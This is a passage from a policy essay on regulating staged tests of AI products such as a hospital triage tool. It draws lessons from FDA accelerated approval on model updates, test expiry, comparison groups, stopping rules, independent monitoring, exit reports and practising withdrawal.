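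The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that a regulator's power to stop a sale also gives companies a much stronger reason to hand over safety information. A company with a popular product already on the market has less to gain from explaining the product's faults.

### What if the model changes midway?

Staged expansion depends on the product in the third stage being the same one that passed the second. If a developer changes the model after 3,000 clean cases, the new version strictly has none. A triage tool that sees 500 patients a month and gets a new model every month would never have more than 500 cases per version. Its possible harm rate would stay at 0.6% even if the test ran for ten years without a known mistake.

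According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), researchers can find out whether an AI tool works without knowing how it works, as they often do with drugs. The harder problem is that the tool and its surroundings keep changing while researchers test it.

The simplest remedy is to update the model only between stages. The rule needs an exception for urgent fixes, because correcting a dangerous fault matters more than keeping the data clean.

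Drug regulators face a milder version of this problem when a company changes a licensed medicine. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) explains that in the EU and the UK, the company can make minor changes, such as a small adjustment to manufacturing, by notifying the regulator, but needs prior approval for changes that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness. The paper suggests that major modifications to AI models might need similar approval if the original models required approval.

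Sorting is harder for AI, since a little extra training can change a model's behaviour in ways its developer didn't expect. It makes more sense to judge an update by what the model now does. The hospital could run its 500 recorded cases through the new version and compare the ratings. It would be reassuring if all 500 matched, but by the 3/*n* rule the two versions could still disagree on 0.6% of future patients, or 240 in 40,000.

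Small changes also add up. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes "predicate creep" in medical devices, in which each new device gets clearance because it resembles an earlier one, until the latest is very different from anything the FDA originally examined. Developers should therefore compare each update with the version originally tested as well as with the previous one.

A small vendor may build its triage tool on another company's model, and that company may retire the model on its own schedule. If this happens during the test, the vendor has to end the test or continue with a model it hasn't tested. It can ask for advance notice in its contract, but it may not have the bargaining power to keep the old model running.

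### Automatic expiry

Automatic expiry would have locked the triage tool on its end date unless someone decided to keep it. The FCA's restricted licences have a similar effect.

A company can get around a test's expiry date by renewing the test repeatedly or by describing almost the same test as a new one. The EU's time limit may allow this. Counting the total time that a product and its close variants have spent in testing would help.

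The company can also let people become dependent on the tool, so that switching it off looks, and sometimes is, more dangerous than leaving it on. When the test expires, it should therefore close to new users first, and existing users should then have a short, fixed period to go back to what they did before.

### What happened to the FDA's deadlines?

Under US drug regulation, a product can stay on sale by default after a deadline passes. Since 1992, the FDA has given some drugs for serious diseases accelerated approval, based on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, that they are reasonably likely to benefit patients. The company can then sell the drug but must complete a trial on an agreed timetable to confirm the benefit.

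These drugs have been approved, so this is not pre-approval testing. But it raises the question of what makes a company finish an evaluation once it has customers.

Anjali Deshmukh and colleagues studied 177 requirements for confirmatory trials after accelerated approval, covering 2012 to 2021. The trials took a median of 3.5 years from approval to completion, according to HCPLive, a medical news site. Eglovitch reported in *Study: Half of confirmatory studies for accelerated approvals are late* (2023) that companies missed the deadline for more than half and faced few consequences.

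The US health department's inspector general reviewed all 278 accelerated approvals that the FDA's main drug centre had granted by the end of 2021. HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that 104 of them had incomplete trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were five to nearly 12 years late. The rate is lower than Deshmukh's partly because it excludes trials that finished late. From 2018 to 2021, the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on the 18 drugs with overdue trials.

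Bad results did not always end sales quickly either. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) describes a study of four cancer drug uses that eventually lost their approval. The withdrawals came between one and 47 months after the first public report of a negative trial.

#### The powers Congress added in 2022

In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval or within a set time afterwards. Companies must now report their progress every six months. The law also replaced a slow withdrawal process with a shorter one that still lets companies appeal (*Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* describes both).

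Evidence supports the focus on when trials start. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, examined 102 uses of cancer drugs that moved from accelerated to full approval. The median wait was 2.78 years if the confirmatory trial was already running at accelerated approval, and 5.59 years if it wasn't. Companies with more promising drugs may have started their trials sooner, so an early start may not explain the whole gap.

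Early results under the new law are encouraging. Ten of 11 novel drugs that received accelerated approval in 2023 had confirmatory trials under way or finished, according to Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?*. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that the FDA used its new powers in February 2024 to withdraw Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug. It also reports that the time from accelerated approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 between 2013 and 2023. Little of that fall can be due to the law, which took effect only at the end of the period.

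A finished trial does not always confirm a benefit. Fierce Pharma's *'Most' cancer meds approved under FDA's accelerated pathway couldn't prove survival benefit* describes a study of 46 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017. The FDA converted 63% to full approval, although only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. One conversion followed a negative trial. In a separate review of 24 drugs, HHS OIG found three that the FDA had approved despite concerns among its own reviewers or advisers. Two of the three are now off the market.

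Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group, views accelerated approval more favorably, pointing out that most accelerated approvals become full ones, typically in under four years. Those years matter a great deal to a patient with no other treatment, and a rule that ended every approval as soon as its trial ran late would take away useful drugs along with useless ones.

The most useful lesson for AI is to start the comparison before expanding the test. If a hospital puts a triage tool on every ward and promises a study later, it will have no wards without the tool to use for comparison.

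### Comparison groups and stopping rules

Many of the harms that matter in an AI test also happen without AI, so only a comparison can show what the tool contributed. Suppose one patient in 1,000 now suffers a serious delay and the tool doubles that rate. A randomised trial would need roughly 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Adding a comparison group therefore makes it even harder to recruit enough patients to study rare harms, though detecting a change in something common, such as waiting times, takes far fewer.

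Because the tool is software, the hospital could easily arrange the comparison by switching it on for randomly chosen shifts. It would then need more patients than if it randomized them individually, because patients on the same shift share the same staff.

A company can weaken a comparison by choosing a convenient measure. In Utah, the main early result was how often doctors agreed with the AI. Like tumour shrinkage in a cancer trial, agreement is quick to measure and probably related to patients' health, but a good result doesn't prove that anyone is better off.

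Stopping rules can also look stricter than they are. Suppose the hospital will halt the test if the tool underrates more than 2% of the patients who later need intensive care. If 5% of all patients need it, a 500-patient test includes only 25 such patients. One mistake would be an error rate of 4%, enough to halt the test. Even with no mistakes, the tool's true error rate could still be about 11%. To be confident that the rate is below 2%, the hospital would need 150 of these patients with no mistakes, or about 3,000 patients in total.

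Once a test is going well commercially, people will find reasons why a particular failure shouldn't count. A rule for responding to harm should therefore define the harm in advance, and someone other than the developer should decide whether it has occurred. It also helps if the first response is to return the test to an earlier stage, as with Nolla in Utah and Cruise in California, because people will probably use such a rule more readily than one that can only end the project.

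### Charging, monitoring and exit reports

Limits on charging restrain AI developers much less than makers of unapproved drugs, because an AI developer may be willing to give a preview away to win users and collect their data. A ban on charging needs a matching limit on what the developer can do with that data, or the company will profit from the data instead.

Under such a ban, a small company may be unable to afford a long test without income, while Google can. Letting companies recover their direct costs, as the FDA does, seems a fair compromise.

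Independent monitors can find problems that the organisation running a test would rather not look for, as University of Essex researchers did in London's facial recognition trials. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that independent and government audits have consistently been better than audits a company runs or pays for, though several of the studies it cites concern financial audits, not AI.

Fully independent assessors are hard to find because AI companies employ so many of the experts. The FDA has faced a similar problem, and has regularly let advisers with conflicts of interest take part because it needed their knowledge. The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists favours as assessors may come closer to independence. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money.

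A monitor also needs the raw records and the power to pause a test. Neither the Essex researchers nor Zurich's ethics committee had that power.

Exit reports let other people learn from a test and check whether it stayed within its limits, though they don't limit it directly. Ahern notes that little research exists on whether regulatory sandboxes work, and published reports would help to fill that gap. They could be short, giving the versions tested, the planned and actual numbers of people, the dates, the known harms and the decision at the end.

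If every test has to appear in a public register before it starts, outsiders can at least see when a company publishes only its successes or never finishes a test. None of the items above requires a company to disclose how its model works, but companies will object that reports reveal trade secrets. Ahern lists confidentiality among the worries that could keep companies out of EU sandboxes.

### Practising withdrawal

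A plan to withdraw an AI system is worth little until someone has tried it. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5, Anthropic could comply only by switching it off for everyone. The triage hospital would have difficulty finding nurses who could still work without the tool.

The hospital could run one shift a week without the tool. This would keep the nurses in practice and show whether the department could cope if the vendor went bankrupt. If the hospital chose those shifts at random, it would also get a comparison group at almost no extra cost.

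The Ada Lovelace Institute wants the law to require developers, companies that use their models and services that host those models to restrict or retire any model that proves harmful. That would work for a model on a company's own servers, but not for weights that people have already downloaded.

### Would strict limits push companies to launch untested?

If testing is slow and expensive but launching is easy, a sensible company may skip the test. This is a real risk in the EU, where until December 2027 the AI Act attaches fewer conditions to selling a high-risk system than to testing one. Ahern adds that sandboxes there are voluntary, can't relax the law during the test and don't entitle a company to pass its conformity assessment afterwards. Companies may therefore decide not to use one.

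Cancer drugs may show a similar pattern. According to RAPS, a study of 385 approvals from 2006 to 2025 raised concerns that the FDA was underusing accelerated approval, even as more approvals relied on trials without a control group. A company whose drug gets regular approval on early evidence doesn't have the same duty to confirm the drug's benefit. The study doesn't prove that tougher deadlines drove companies to seek regular approval, but that would be an understandable response.

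This is a good argument against putting strict limits on tests alone, but it does little to support weak limits, because a test that can grow indefinitely is already an untested launch. Drug companies accept years of trials mainly because they can't sell a drug without them. If launching a risky AI system required at least as much evidence as expanding a test, companies would gain nothing by skipping the test.

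Critics reply that such a requirement would do more harm than the AI. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 opinion piece, blames slow approval of heart drugs for thousands of deaths a year and warns that only large companies could afford the process. It adds that AI models often last just 10 to 15 months. A six-month test would take up 40% to 60% of that time, a serious loss if the model could be finding cancers.

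The burden of these limits is a reason to reserve the strictest ones for systems that can do serious harm, and to count evidence from one version towards the next when the two behave alike. It is also a reason to prefer staged tests to a complete ban before approval, since some people get the benefits while the evidence builds up. The Ada Lovelace Institute shares the concern about small companies and suggests lighter requirements for those with few users.

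The US is unlikely to require approval soon. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said the administration was considering releasing advanced models only once they had been "proven safe". By July Sriram Krishnan, the White House's departing AI adviser, said the administration would not require formal licences, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Lawyers would also dispute whether any such law was constitutional. The opinion piece suggests that it would be an unconstitutional restraint on speech, while *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that a licensing system with proper procedures would survive. Even *Certified Safe* (2024), which supports approval for the most advanced models, calls for several preparatory steps first.

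Regulators can give companies a reason to run a proper test, as the FCA has done with its sandbox. Buyers can do even more, because they don't have to wait for a new law. If large hospital groups refused to buy a triage tool without a published exit report, a vendor that skipped the test would have far fewer customers.
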